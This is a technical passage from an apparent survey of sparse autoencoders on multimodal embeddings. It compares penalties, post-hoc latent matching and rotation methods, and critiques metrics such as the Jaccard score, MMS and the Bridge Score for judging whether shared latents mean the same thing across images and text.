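The exact thresholds depend on the tied weights. If the encoder can produce any latent values while decoder directions keep length one, the values can shrink to reduce the group-sparse penalty before any merging occurs. Merging then starts at λ = 0.91, and the feature switches off at λ = 2.45. The Iso-Energy threshold falls to 0.5. Merging still loses a quarter of the energy in both cases, because that loss depends only on the decoder direction.

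The group-sparse thresholds also shrink with the latent values, so we can roughly compare them with real training. Kaushik and colleagues used embeddings of length one and k = 32. If 32 latents at right angles contribute equally, each has a value of about 0.18. Directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 would then merge at a λ of about 0.11 and switch off at 0.22. At the λ of 0.05 they chose for CLIP, only directions with a similarity above about 0.8 would merge.

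This may help explain why the penalty left most single-modality latents in place on SigLIP2 and AIMv2. It used λ = 0.01 for those two models, which would merge only directions with a similarity above about 0.97. A stronger penalty might have merged more directions but made reconstruction worse.

The formula for Iso-Energy doesn't carry over as easily, because it uses the raw product of the two codes, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues scale each code to length one. A model with a single concept also cannot reproduce the failure they observed, in which some latents activate on every input. Every input in such a model contains the concept, so a latent that always activates is never wrong.

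### Tests with known directions

Lee and colleagues tested the argument on synthetic embeddings with 256 dimensions. The data included 1,024 concepts shared by images and text, 512 found only in images, and 512 found only in text. Each concept had a 1% chance of being present in a sample. They varied the cosine distance between a shared concept's image direction and its text direction. They compared one shared autoencoder with 8,192 latents to two separate ones with 4,096 latents each, all with k = 16.

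A concept counted as collapsed if the same latent was closest to both its image direction and its text direction. In the shared autoencoder, collapse happened when the two directions were close but not identical, and it raised the error in reconstructing both the embeddings and the true directions. The separate autoencoders could not collapse concepts, because no latent serves both modalities.

At a distance of zero, the shared autoencoder did better than the separate ones. One latent can then represent a concept in both modalities without any loss. That latent is also trained on both the images and the captions that contain the concept, while each separate autoencoder is trained on only half of these examples.

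The collapse at small distances supports the claim that merging directions worsens reconstruction, but it does not occur when the theory says it should. The data had 3,072 distinct directions, so 8,192 latents were more than enough to give each one its own. According to the theory, the best solution then has no collapse. Training probably failed to reach that solution because the improvement would have been small. At a distance of 0.05, separating two merged directions recovers only 2.5% of the feature's energy in each modality, and each concept appeared in only about 500 of the 50,000 training pairs. The inputs also contained about 15 concepts at a time, far from the theory's limit of one.

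In another experiment, Lee and colleagues fixed the distance at 0.5 and varied the strength of the two penalties. Strengthening the Iso-Energy penalty made the codes agree better but worsened the recovery of the true directions. Strengthening the group-sparse penalty eventually worsened both agreement and recovery as features switched off. These results match the direction of the trade-off that the theory predicts, but not its exact thresholds.

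On real CLIP embeddings, the ordinary shared autoencoder reconstructed almost as well as separate ones, with an error of 0.090 versus 0.089. This suggests that it mostly splits concepts instead of merging them, so the main loss is agreement between the codes. Adding the group-sparse penalty raised the error to 0.105. Merging every feature at a cosine similarity of 0.5 would have added far more error, about a quarter of the embeddings' energy, so most features probably remained separate.

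### Splits without different directions

The modality split may have causes other than different directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether each latent's direction separates images from text by using it as a classifier. Most latents fired for only one modality, but many directions had an accuracy near 50%, especially on CLIP and AIMv2, which means they were almost unrelated to modality.

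Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity rule, which can turn a small, consistent difference between inputs into a difference in whether a latent fires at all. Suppose a latent typically has a pre-activation of 1.0 for photographs of cats and 0.8 for captions about them, and it must reach 0.9 to be among the k largest. The latent then usually fires for the photographs but not for the captions, although both contain the feature at similar strength.

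One of Dhimoïla and colleagues' synthetic datasets provides a clearer counterexample. The image and text directions of each shared concept had a cosine similarity of 0.999, but the autoencoder without a penalty still learned single-modality latents. Lee and colleagues' theory technically allows this, because separate latents are slightly better whenever the two directions differ at all. But splitting would recover only 0.05% of a feature's energy, and Lee and colleagues' shared autoencoder tended to merge close directions. Dhimoïla and colleagues chose latents by matching pursuit, which they say may be prone to learning duplicates of strong features. This could explain the different result.

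How much is lost by merging a concept's split latents depends on why they split. If the concept's image and text directions nearly coincide and only the selection rule separates them, a penalty can merge the latents with almost no loss. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, a merged latent loses a quarter of the feature's energy unless other latents represent the rest. Real embeddings probably contain both kinds of concept, and the average distance of about 0.5 doesn't show how many of each there are.

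### One decoder or several

The merging loss depends on having a single decoder. If each stream has its own decoder, latent 279 can have direction φ in the image decoder and ψ in the text decoder. If its value is 1 for both inputs, it reconstructs both perfectly, whatever the angle between φ and ψ. Global top-k, crosscoders and universal sparse autoencoders all allow a latent to have different directions for different inputs.

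Lee and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't explain why these methods reconstruct worse than separate autoencoders. The extra reconstruction error must come from the other constraints already described: the shared budget of k latents under global top-k, the single value per latent in a crosscoder, and the need to predict every stream from one stream's code in a universal sparse autoencoder. SPARC's cross-reconstruction loss doesn't require equal directions either.

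Separate decoders let streams share a latent without penalty, but they don't ensure that this happens. When latents are selected separately for each stream, different latents can still represent the same concept, such as cats. Global top-k and top-k crosscoders discourage this because separate latents use up more of the shared limit on active latents.

SAVERA and VL-SAE combine a shared encoder with separate decoders. This removes the error from using a common decoder direction, but the encoder still has to detect the concept along two directions. Suppose the image and text directions are 60 degrees apart. A latent whose encoder row points along their average has a pre-activation of 0.87 for either one. A competing latent that matches the image direction exactly has a pre-activation of 1 for the image and 0.5 for the text, so it would outrank the shared latent for images. The encoder could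 then split the concept by modality again.

Even when a latent is perfectly shared, its image and text directions are not interchangeable in edits. Suppose the image and text directions for cats are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding the text direction to an image embedding moves it 0.5 along the image direction and 0.87 perpendicular to it, which changes something else. With separate decoders, one can instead raise the latent's value and add the image decoder's direction.

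Differences in direction can also make latents harder to name. A common method names each latent with the word or phrase whose CLIP text embedding is closest to its decoder direction, but this can fail if the latent represents an image feature. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize blonde hair in celebrity photographs, then listed the seven latents whose directions contributed most to its decision. With an ordinary autoencoder, their names included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". With the group-sparse penalty and mask, six of the seven names referred to blonde people or to Britney Spears, and the other was "golden retriever". This is only one classifier, but it suggests that a direction between the image and text directions can be easier to name even if it reconstructs both less accurately.

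## Can separately trained autoencoders be matched afterwards?

Training separate autoencoders on images and captions eliminates the merging loss, because a concept's two directions no longer have to become one. But the two autoencoders number their latents independently. Post-hoc matching fixes this after training by pairing latents across the autoencoders and giving each pair a shared number. Lee and colleagues propose it as a replacement for alignment penalties.

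### The steps

1. Train one autoencoder per stream, using reconstruction error alone.
2. Encode paired data with both autoencoders. For every image latent i and text latent j, compute the correlation of their values across the pairs, where z is the photograph's code, w is the caption's code and σ is a standard deviation: c[i, j] = Cov(z[i], w[j]) / (σ(z[i]) σ(w[j])).
3. Find the one-to-one assignment of image latents to text latents with the highest total correlation.
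4. Renumber the text latents to agree, by reordering the rows of the text encoder and the columns of the text decoder.

Renumbering the latents doesn't change any reconstruction. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a stream with values ten times as large can't dominate the matching, though it can dominate the sums in global top-k.

The third step is harder than it looks. Suppose each autoencoder has three latents, with these correlations:

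| | Text latent 1 | Text latent 2 | Text latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image latent 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Image latent 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Image latent 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If we go down the rows and match each image latent to the most correlated text latent still available, we pair 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and 3 with 3, for a total of 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.5. The assignment with the highest total pairs image latent 1 with text latent 2, image latent 2 with text latent 1, and 3 with 3, for a total of 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.9. Text latents 1 and 2 then swap positions, so the text code (0, 2.6, 1.8) becomes (2.6, 0, 1.8). This assignment leaves out the pair with the highest correlation in the table, so if that pair was a true match, maximizing the total gives the wrong result.

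There are n! possible assignments for n latents, so three latents have only six. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment in time that grows roughly as n³, which is manageable for several thousand latents.

A looser rule allows several latents to have the same match. *Towards Universality* (2024) uses it to compare Pythia with Mamba, a language model of a different architecture, matching each Pythia latent to the Mamba latent whose activations correlate with it most. In the table, this rule would match image latents 1 and 2 to text latent 1, so it doesn't produce a common numbering. For autoencoders trained on the same network, the choice of rule makes little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules, applied to decoder directions, gave sets of matched latents with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

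### Matching compared with penalties

Lee and colleagues compared matching against the two penalties on the smaller CLIP model (ViT-B/32). They trained on 2.82 million captioned images from CC3M, with k = 32. All methods had the same total number of parameters. The shared autoencoders had 8,192 latents, so the separate ones presumably had 4,096 each. The retrieval columns show Recall@1 on MS COCO (how often the true partner ranks first), and every figure is an average over three runs.

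| Method | Reconstruction error | Image to text | Text to image | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| With Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| With group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate, before matching | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, after matching | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

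Before matching, the separate autoencoders classify ImageNet photographs no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Renumbering their features alone raises accuracy to 25.1%, slightly below that of autoencoders trained with the group-sparse penalty. In retrieval, the matched autoencoders score more than twice as high as those trained with the penalty, and they have a lower reconstruction error.

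The advantage is less consistent in other settings. The table shows image-to-text Recall@1, followed by zero-shot accuracy.

| Model | Retrieval: shared | Retrieval: group-sparse | Retrieval: matched | Zero-shot: shared | Zero-shot: group-sparse | Zero-shot: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP, k = 16 | 3.0% | 5.1% | 13.3% | 12.6% | 20.3% | 22.9% |
| Smaller CLIP, k = 64 | 9.8% | 11.8% | 11.2% | 15.0% | 33.0% | 19.3% |
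| Larger CLIP, k = 32 | 18.2% | 14.2% | 22.6% | 38.9% | 45.0% | 35.9% |
| Smaller OpenCLIP, k = 32 | 8.9% | 10.1% | 21.0% | 18.7% | 34.3% | 29.2% |
| Larger OpenCLIP, k = 32 | 26.5% | 23.7% | 27.4% | 50.9% | 53.9% | 42.4% |

On the larger OpenCLIP model, matching's lead in image-to-text retrieval is smaller than the variation between its runs. On both larger models, matching classifies ImageNet photographs less accurately than the plain shared autoencoder. This may be because ImageNet has many narrow classes, such as dog breeds, that captions seldom name. The correlations between latents for those classes would then be estimated from few examples, whereas a shared autoencoder can rely on CLIP's own alignment and doesn't need to estimate correlations.

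Lee and colleagues did not test global top-k here or in their appendices. SPARC's 3.4% for finding the right caption comes from Open Images, with different encoders and a different pool of candidates, so it can't replace the missing comparison. Matching, like the penalties, avoids the mismatch global top-k creates between training and encoding a caption alone.

Lee and colleagues checked the pairs against human labels, again using their 65 MS COCO categories. For each category, they chose the image latent and the text latent that best detected it. Matching had paired those two latents for 29 categories. The other 36 are not all errors, because several latents may detect the same object about equally well. The plain shared autoencoder used the same latent for images and text in 16 categories, the version with the Iso-Energy penalty in 18, and the group-sparse version in 5.

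Matched latents also worked best for editing image embeddings. For each of 80 object categories, such as elephants, Lee and colleagues found the text latent that responded most to captions mentioning the object. They added the decoder direction of its matched image latent to the embeddings of 100 photographs without the object. Searches with these edited embeddings ranked photographs of the object higher than searches using autoencoders trained with either penalty. This test suits separate autoencoders because they provide a text direction for finding a concept and an image direction for editing.

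### Latents without a partner

One-to-one matching gives every live latent a partner, even those with no counterpart in the other autoencoder. An image latent for blurred backgrounds, which captions rarely mention, is still paired with a leftover text latent. Such mismatches do limited harm in search, since unrelated latents seldom fire together. They are worse for interpretation, because someone who names the pair from photographs would give the text latent the wrong name.

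Paulo and Belrose use the term "orphans" for latents without a close counterpart. They matched a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations to one for characters inside longer words, with an alignment of only 0.10.

Dropping weakly correlated pairs would remove many of these, but the right threshold is unclear. Suppose an image latent fires on 1,000 photographs of cats in a large collection, and a text latent fires on the 250 captions that mention the cat. If each latent has a constant value when active, their correlation is about √(250/1,000) = 0.5, even though both represent cats perfectly. Latents for snow in photographs and skiing in captions could correlate just as strongly.

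The seed experiments showed that private features are not the only source of orphans. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap between runs fell as the number of latents or k increased, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty also overlapped more between runs than those with TopK. The effect of k may partly explain why matching's retrieval score on the smaller CLIP model fell from 16.0% at k = 32 to 11.2% at k = 64.

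The latents that fail to recur are mostly rare and low-level. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5%. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable latents and 11% of the stable ones. Matching may therefore lose fewer important features than one would expect from the number of unmatched latents.

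Gerasimov and colleagues also built more reproducible autoencoders by pooling latents from several runs, keeping those most likely to reappear, and briefly training the result. These autoencoders reconstructed almost as well as ordinary ones. Doing this for each stream before matching might leave fewer unmatched latents, but they did not try matching across streams.

Autoencoders trained on different networks have even fewer good pairs. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired latents from different language models by correlation, again letting several choose the same partner. It then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top keyword in common, and cases where several latents had chosen the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

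The models may share more than 20% of their features, because the filters also remove punctuation features that both models may have. The remaining pairs had similar geometry. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, their decoder directions scored 0.70 on a measure of alignment after a linear transformation, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. This is evidence that the models share a core of features, but it doesn't show what the discarded latents represent.

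Two latents with closely matched directions can still affect the network's output differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five autoencoders in each of three settings on DINOv2 or SigLIP's image encoder and matched their decoder directions with the Hungarian algorithm. Li then removed a latent's contribution from the network's activations, separately removed its partner's, and compared the resulting changes in the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the first change's squared size. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the setting, and none passed when Li shuffled the partners.

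Li also derives a cheaper test that needs only the contributions at the layer where the autoencoders operate. The relative squared difference there is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the latents' values across image patches, and r is the ratio of the sizes of those values. With r = 1, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.9, the difference is 0.29, so the pair fails although both similarities are high. This test gave a different result from the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting.

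### When one autoencoder splits a concept

Suppose the image autoencoder has one latent for dogs, while the text autoencoder has one for puppies and another for adult dogs, each active on half of the dog captions. Both text latents have a correlation of about 0.71 with the image latent, but only one can be paired with it. If the puppy latent is chosen, a photo of an adult dog and its caption activate latents with different numbers, so the dog contributes nothing to the match between photo and caption.

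A rotation of the text codes can handle this case. It could send the puppy latent to 0.71 times the dog coordinate plus 0.71 times a second coordinate, and the adult-dog latent to 0.71 times the dog coordinate minus 0.71 times the second. Both kinds of caption would then partly match photographs of dogs. The rotation can't send both latents entirely to the dog coordinate, because rotations keep them at right angles.

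Lee and colleagues tested several such methods on the same pair of autoencoders. Sinkhorn optimal transport can match one latent to several others, and its parameter ε controls how widely the match is spread. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation that best maps one set of codes onto the other. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds combinations of latents in each stream that correlate most strongly with each other. The table shows Recall@1 on MS COCO.

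| Method | Image to text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 18.7% | 11.4% |
| Sinkhorn, ε = 0.01 | 19.4% | 12.9% |
| Sinkhorn, ε = 0.05 | 18.0% | 7.5% |
| Procrustes | 25.5% | 17.5% |
| CCA, 256 dimensions | 18.0% | 11.6% |
| CCA, 1,024 dimensions | 20.9% | 12.3% |

These are single runs, and the Hungarian result is well above the 16.0% average from the main comparison, so the smaller differences mean little. Procrustes leads by enough to suggest that one-to-one matching misses much of what the two codes have in common.

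However, the rotation loses the interpretable latents that most users want from matching. Coordinate 279 of a rotated text code is a mixture of many text latents, some with negative weights, so it no longer represents one thing a person can name. Procrustes is better for search, and the Hungarian algorithm is better for interpreting individual latents.

### Paired data and further streams

Separate autoencoders can each be trained on a large unpaired dataset, but matching their latents requires paired data, and rare latents require a lot of it. Lan and colleagues computed correlations on 22,500 to 30,000 tokens for most of their models. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire only two or three times in such a sample, too few for a reliable correlation. They also had to choose models that divide text into the same tokens, because they compared activations token by token.

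With three streams, matching images to captions, captions to DINO and DINO to images separately can give assignments that contradict each other. Matching every stream to a single reference avoids this, but a feature missing from the reference then has no reliable index, even if all the other streams share it.

### Rotating the activations before training

A rotation can also come before the autoencoder. Instead of matching finished latents, one brings the activation spaces into agreement and then trains a single autoencoder on all of them. If the rows of X and Y hold two streams' activations for the same samples, orthogonal Procrustes finds the matrix R that minimizes

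‖XR − Y‖²

where R can only rotate or reflect the space. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which gives R = UVᵀ.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied an autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia 70M to the activations of another copy trained from a different random seed. The autoencoder reconstructed these activations worse than always predicting their average would. After one rotation, fitted on a single batch, the explained variance came within 0.025 of its value on the original copy. Networks can thus have nearly the same features in different coordinates. If they do, a shared autoencoder without the rotation would have to learn each feature several times.

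McCann also found that 98% of the latents of separately trained autoencoders had partners with a cosine similarity above 0.5, before any rotation. If the networks' coordinates really differ by a random rotation, their feature directions shouldn't align so well. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights, which could explain the similarity. Paulo and Belrose suspect that shared starting weights inflated an earlier study's matches between layers of Gemma 2.

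Rotating one space into another has stricter requirements than correlation matching, which needs only the latents' values. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), rotation requires vectors with the same number of dimensions, a linear relation between the spaces, and known correspondences. The first requirement rules out rotating CLIP's vectors directly into DINO's.

A rotation also preserves the angles within each stream. If cats and dogs are 40 degrees apart in images and 60 degrees apart in captions, no rotation can align both concepts exactly. A rotation could bring each concept's image and caption directions within 10 degrees of each other, and merging those two directions would then lose less than 1% of a feature's energy. Encoders for different modalities may be harder to align. *ROSETTA* (2026) argues that the rotation they need varies across regions of the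 space, so no single rotation can align them.

Learned adapters are more flexible. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps several language models into a common space and trains one TopK autoencoder there, with 32,768 latents and k = 32. The autoencoder had no dead latents. It left 13% to 15% of the variance unexplained on the four models used in training, and 11% on a fifth, OLMo, which was given an adapter but not used to train the autoencoder. If those figures describe activations in the common space, they exclude any information the adapters discard.

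## How can one tell whether a shared latent means the same thing for every input?

Shared codes, penalties and matching are all meant to make each shared latent represent the same thing for every input. For example, if latent 279 represents cats in both photographs and captions, a person has to name it only once. But a shared number is weak evidence of shared meaning, because some methods would produce it, and even similar lists of top examples, if one input's values carried no information.

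### Agreement created by the selection rule

Suppose global top-k selects latent 279 for 200 test samples because its image pre-activations on them are large. Of the photographs, 180 show cats and 20 show dogs. Its text pre-activations on these samples are random positive numbers, so the latent is active in both streams, but its text values are unrelated to the captions.

The Jaccard score that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues use compares the labels of the 50 samples with the largest values in each stream. If the image values rank cats above dogs, the image stream's 50 samples are all cats. The text stream's 50 are a random draw from the same 200 samples, so on average they contain 45 cats and 5 dogs. The smaller of the two streams' counts for each label add up to 45 and the larger ones to 55, so the score is 45/55, or 0.82.

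Under local top-k, the random text values could be large on any test sample. If 2% of all test photographs showed cats, the 50 samples with the largest text values would include about one cat, and the score would be about 0.01.

In SPARC, 64 of 8,192 latents are selected for each of about 125,000 test samples, so the average latent has a shared set of about 1,000 samples. The label purity results offer a rough check on whether the text values are random within such sets. On average, the most common label covers 53% of all the samples that activate a text latent and 65% of the 50 samples with the largest text values. If the values were random, the second share would also be near 53%, or slightly higher because chance tends to raise the top label's share in a small sample. For CLIP's image stream, the share rises from 53% to about 70%. The text values in full SPARC therefore carry information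 about content, though apparently less than the image values.

This check covers only full SPARC. Global top-k without cross-reconstruction is more worrying, because only the selection rule connects its streams, yet it has a Jaccard score of 0.73.

### Retrieval ranks the versions differently

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also tested retrieval. They took a sample's code in one stream, ranked all codes in another stream by cosine similarity, and counted how often the same sample's code ranked first (Recall@1). They trained separate versions for Open Images and MS COCO.

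| Version | Open Images: CLIP image to DINO | Open Images: CLIP image to text | MS COCO: CLIP image to DINO | MS COCO: CLIP image to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, with cross-reconstruction | 35.2% | 3.4% | 76.2% | 42.1% |
| Global, without | 7.8% | 1.0% | 25.9% | 18.1% |
| Local, with cross-reconstruction | 36.6% | 1.1% | 69.4% | 36.5% |
| Local, without | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Open Images, global top-k without cross-reconstruction finds the right DINO code for only 7.8% of photographs, despite its Jaccard score of 0.73. Local top-k with cross-reconstruction has a Jaccard score of 0.26 but finds the right code for 36.6%, slightly more than full SPARC does.

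Averaging might explain part of this mismatch. The Jaccard score averages three pairs of streams, two of which include text, while this search uses only the two image models. But the same reversal appears on MS COCO, where local top-k with cross-reconstruction beats global top-k without it in all six search directions, including those that involve text.

The Jaccard score evaluates one latent at a time, uses only its largest values, and counts two photographs with the same labels as equivalent. Retrieval compares whole codes and requires distinguishing one photograph of a cat from all the others. Latents for broad categories could therefore score well on Jaccard and poorly on retrieval. Whole codes can also match well when their individual coordinates have no clear meaning, as the rotated codes did in the comparison of matching methods.

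Each measure also favors one of SPARC's components. Global top-k restricts every stream's top samples to the same set, which raises the Jaccard score, and cross-reconstruction pushes the streams' codes toward equality, which raises their cosine similarity. Neither measure can therefore show which component does more to give latents a shared meaning.

Retrieval has a better baseline than the Jaccard score. When nothing connects the streams, retrieval is 0.0% in every direction, while the Jaccard score is still 0.17. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also probably encoded each stream separately for this test. If so, the selection rule could not create agreement, and the 7.8% retrieval score would reflect what the encoders learned from global top-k alone. That score is nearly 10,000 times better than guessing among 125,000 samples, so some of the correspondence is real, but it is less than a quarter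 of full SPARC's score.

Adding global selection to cross-reconstruction seems to help. On MS COCO, full SPARC beats the local version in every direction, for example by 76.2% to 69.4% from CLIP images to DINO. On Open Images, it is better at all the searches involving text but slightly worse at matching the two image models, a deficit that might disappear with a different random seed.

The text scores on Open Images are low partly because the test is hard. Even searching with the original CLIP vectors retrieves the right caption for only 9.8% of photographs, probably because many captions fit several pictures. For a photograph of a room with two beds, SPARC returned captions about beds and pillows, but not the photograph's own caption.

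Another example suggests that shared selection helps latents capture the same concept across image models. For a photograph of wheelchair basketball, global top-k returned captions about wheelchair basketball from both models. Local top-k returned captions about ball games without wheelchairs from DINO, and captions about wheelchairs without basketball from CLIP.

### Finding an object from a word

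If a text latent and an image latent have the same meaning, a word should help locate the matching object in a photograph. To test this, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues encoded a class name such as "cat" with CLIP's text stream and took the dot product of that code with the photograph's DINO code. They then used a gradient-based method to find which parts of the photograph contributed most to the result. DINO learned from images alone, so its own vectors can't be compared with text in this way.

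Each map's score on MS COCO is its intersection over union (IoU) with the labeled object, which is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. DINO with full SPARC had a mean IoU of 0.143, compared with 0.129 for local top-k. The same mapping method applied to CLIP's ordinary image–text similarity scored 0.157. SPARC comes close to CLIP, but both locate objects poorly, since two regions of equal size that share only a quarter of their area have an IoU of 0.143.

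It is also unclear how much the word contributes to the score. In another version of the test, the researchers replaced the text code with a list of latents that often fire on the class, and DINO scored 0.137. The text code may pick out the relevant latents as well as labels do, or the choice of latents may matter little, because a map that always highlights the most prominent object would often overlap with the labeled one. Scoring the maps for deliberately wrong words would help decide between these explanations.

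SPARC's documented failures suggest that an object's prominence strongly affects which parts of an image the maps highlight. In a photograph of a bedroom, the words "Wall", "Lamps" and "Pillows" gave nearly identical maps centered on the bed. The maps for "Mouth", "A tie" and "Eyes" all highlighted the lower part of a face, and the maps for a cat's ears, eyes and nose were also similar. For "Trees", "Grass" and "Rocks", the maps favored objects in the foreground. CLIP's maps followed the words more closely in all these examples.

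The words "Banana", "Apple" and "Kiwi" produced different maps of the same photograph, though these maps were less precise than CLIP's. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues present this only as evidence that the text influences the map, not that the maps are meaningful.

Another test used latents for concepts that were absent from the picture. Latents named "flag" and "tiger" correctly stayed at zero in examples without flags or tigers, but some latents named "person" or "car" were active even when the picture showed neither. The naming rule may be partly responsible, since it requires only a little over 30% of a latent's top 50 samples to share a label.

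### Using a second model as a judge

Labels cover only the concepts that someone chose to annotate. The multimodal monosemanticity score (MMS), which Kaushik and colleagues introduced, instead uses a separate image–text model as a judge. For one latent, aᵢ is its value on photograph i, bⱼ is its value on caption j, and Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity that the judge gives the two:

MMS = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼSᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ

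The sums include only the photographs and captions that activate the latent. The result is an average similarity in which strong activations count more. A latent that never fires for one of the modalities scores zero.

Suppose a latent has the value 3 on a photograph of a cat, 1 on a photograph of a car, 2 on a caption about a cat and 1 on a caption about a car. If the judge gives matching subjects a similarity of 0.3 and mismatched ones 0.1, the score is (6 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3) / 12 = 0.22. A latent that fired only for the cat photograph and the cat caption would score 0.3.

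Kaushik and colleagues scored the latents using a CLIP model with a different architecture for images and a separately developed CLAP model for music. Many latents in the ordinary autoencoder scored zero across modalities. The group-sparse penalty produced more latents with high scores, and adding the mask produced more still.

The score does not depend on which caption belongs to which photograph. If the judge's vectors have length one, it is the dot product of two weighted averages, one over photographs and one over captions. The score can therefore be computed without paired data, but a latent could score well even if it never fired for both a photograph and its own caption.

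The score can also miss the problem with random text values. In the earlier example, the weighted average of 180 captions about cats and 20 about dogs would still be close to "cat", so latent 279 would score well. This would be a problem for SPARC if the streams were encoded together, but not for Kaushik and colleagues' autoencoders, where each stream selects its own latents. The judge may also not be fully independent, because two CLIP models may make similar mistakes.

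### Scoring pairs of latents

MMS gives each latent one score, so it cannot find the counterpart of an image latent that has a different number in the text stream. The Bridge Score, from Papadimitriou and colleagues, applies to pairs. For image latent i and text latent j, with values z[i] and w[j] and decoder directions dᵢ and dⱼ, it is

B[i, j] = E[z[i] w[j]] × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The first factor is the average product of the two latents' values over matching photographs and captions. The second is the cosine similarity of their directions. Suppose that in 1% of pairs, image latent 5 has the value 2 and text latent 279 has the value 3, and that they never fire together otherwise. The first factor is then 0.01 × 2 × 3 = 0.06. If their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the Bridge Score is 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03.

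The first factor is larger for latents that fire strongly and often. Two latents that fire on nearly every input can have a large average product that has nothing to do with the content. The correlation that Lee and colleagues use for matching avoids this by subtracting each latent's average.

The second factor relies on a concept having similar directions in both modalities. Lee and colleagues measured a typical cosine distance of about 0.5, at which a true pair gets half the score it would get with identical directions. A pair with perpendicular directions scores zero, however reliably the two latents fire together. The score is undefined for streams whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions, such as CLIP and DINO.

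The Bridge Score is therefore better at suggesting candidates than at confirming a shared meaning. Like correlation, it could also pair snow with skiing.

### Naming a latent twice

People could also name a latent once from the images that activate it and once from the texts that do, then compare the names. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) automated this for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a language model that also accepts images. The study examined the first 5,000 of 131,072 latents in an autoencoder trained on the model's 24th layer.

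For each latent, Lanza and colleagues selected the five images and, separately, the five texts with the highest average activation. A larger model, LLaVA-72B, proposed one name for the images and another for the texts. The researchers then encoded both names with two text encoders, one from CLIP and one from a similar model, ALIGN. They counted the latent as multimodal if the cosine similarity between the names exceeded a threshold with both encoders.

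The result depends heavily on the threshold. Of 249 latents, 223 (90%) passed at 0.7, 132 (53%) at 0.8 and 23 (9%) at 0.9. Lanza and colleagues chose 0.8 as a compromise between coverage and consistency. It would be better to choose the threshold by checking how often the names of two different latents, paired at random, pass. If many of these pairs passed at 0.7, the 90% would be little evidence that the latents mean the same thing for every input.

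The two names are also not fully independent. LLaVA-72B received each image's accompanying question and answer when it named the image latents, and it received the images when it named the text latents. This context may improve the names, but it also lets the model take an image latent's name from the text, or a text latent's name from the image. Repeating the comparison without the context would show how much of the agreement depends on it.

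### Controls

The most direct control for SPARC is to encode each stream alone and recalculate the Jaccard score. In the earlier example, this would lower the score from 0.82 to about 0.01. Lee and colleagues' matched autoencoders always encode each stream separately, so their gain in retrieval after renumbering comes entirely from correspondences between latents.

Another control is to shuffle the pairs, giving a trained SPARC each photograph with a random caption while still forcing both streams to use the same latents. One could then compare the labels of each latent's top photographs with the labels of the photographs that its top captions originally described. A text latent that responds to cats would still have high values for captions about cats, but one with random values would lose any agreement that came only from the matching photograph's influence on which latents were selected.

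Training a new autoencoder on photographs with shuffled captions would measure how much the selection rule raises the Jaccard score. The captions would then contain no information about the photographs beside them, so if both streams' top samples were labeled by their photographs, any score above chance would come from the selection rule.

As a related control, Li shuffled the partners of latents that had been matched across training runs. No shuffled pair passed, so the test can detect false matches, though both latents in each pair came from the same network and the same kind of input.

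Untrained encoders provide a different baseline. If SPARC with random encoder weights had a Jaccard score of 0.5, for example, much of the 0.73 for global top-k alone could be explained without learning. One could also replace CLIP and DINO with untrained copies and train the autoencoder as usual. Any remaining agreement would probably come from simple properties of the inputs, such as the colors in a photograph and the color words in its caption.

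Synthetic data can show whether training with a penalty creates shared concepts that are absent from the data. The penalty from Dhimoïla and colleagues did not appear to do this when the true image and text directions differed, but they simulated only one set of such conditions.

### Changing a latent in one stream

If a latent means the same thing in two streams, raising it in one stream's code should add the expected concept to the other stream's reconstruction and, ideally, change nothing else.

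This test is less demanding than it sounds. Decoders are linear, so raising latent j by δ and decoding for stream t changes the reconstruction by exactly

δDₜ[j]

where Dₜ[j] is the latent's decoder direction. The change is the same whichever caption the code came from. It therefore tests whether the direction represents cats in stream t, but not whether captions about cats activate the latent. Showing a shared meaning requires evidence of both.

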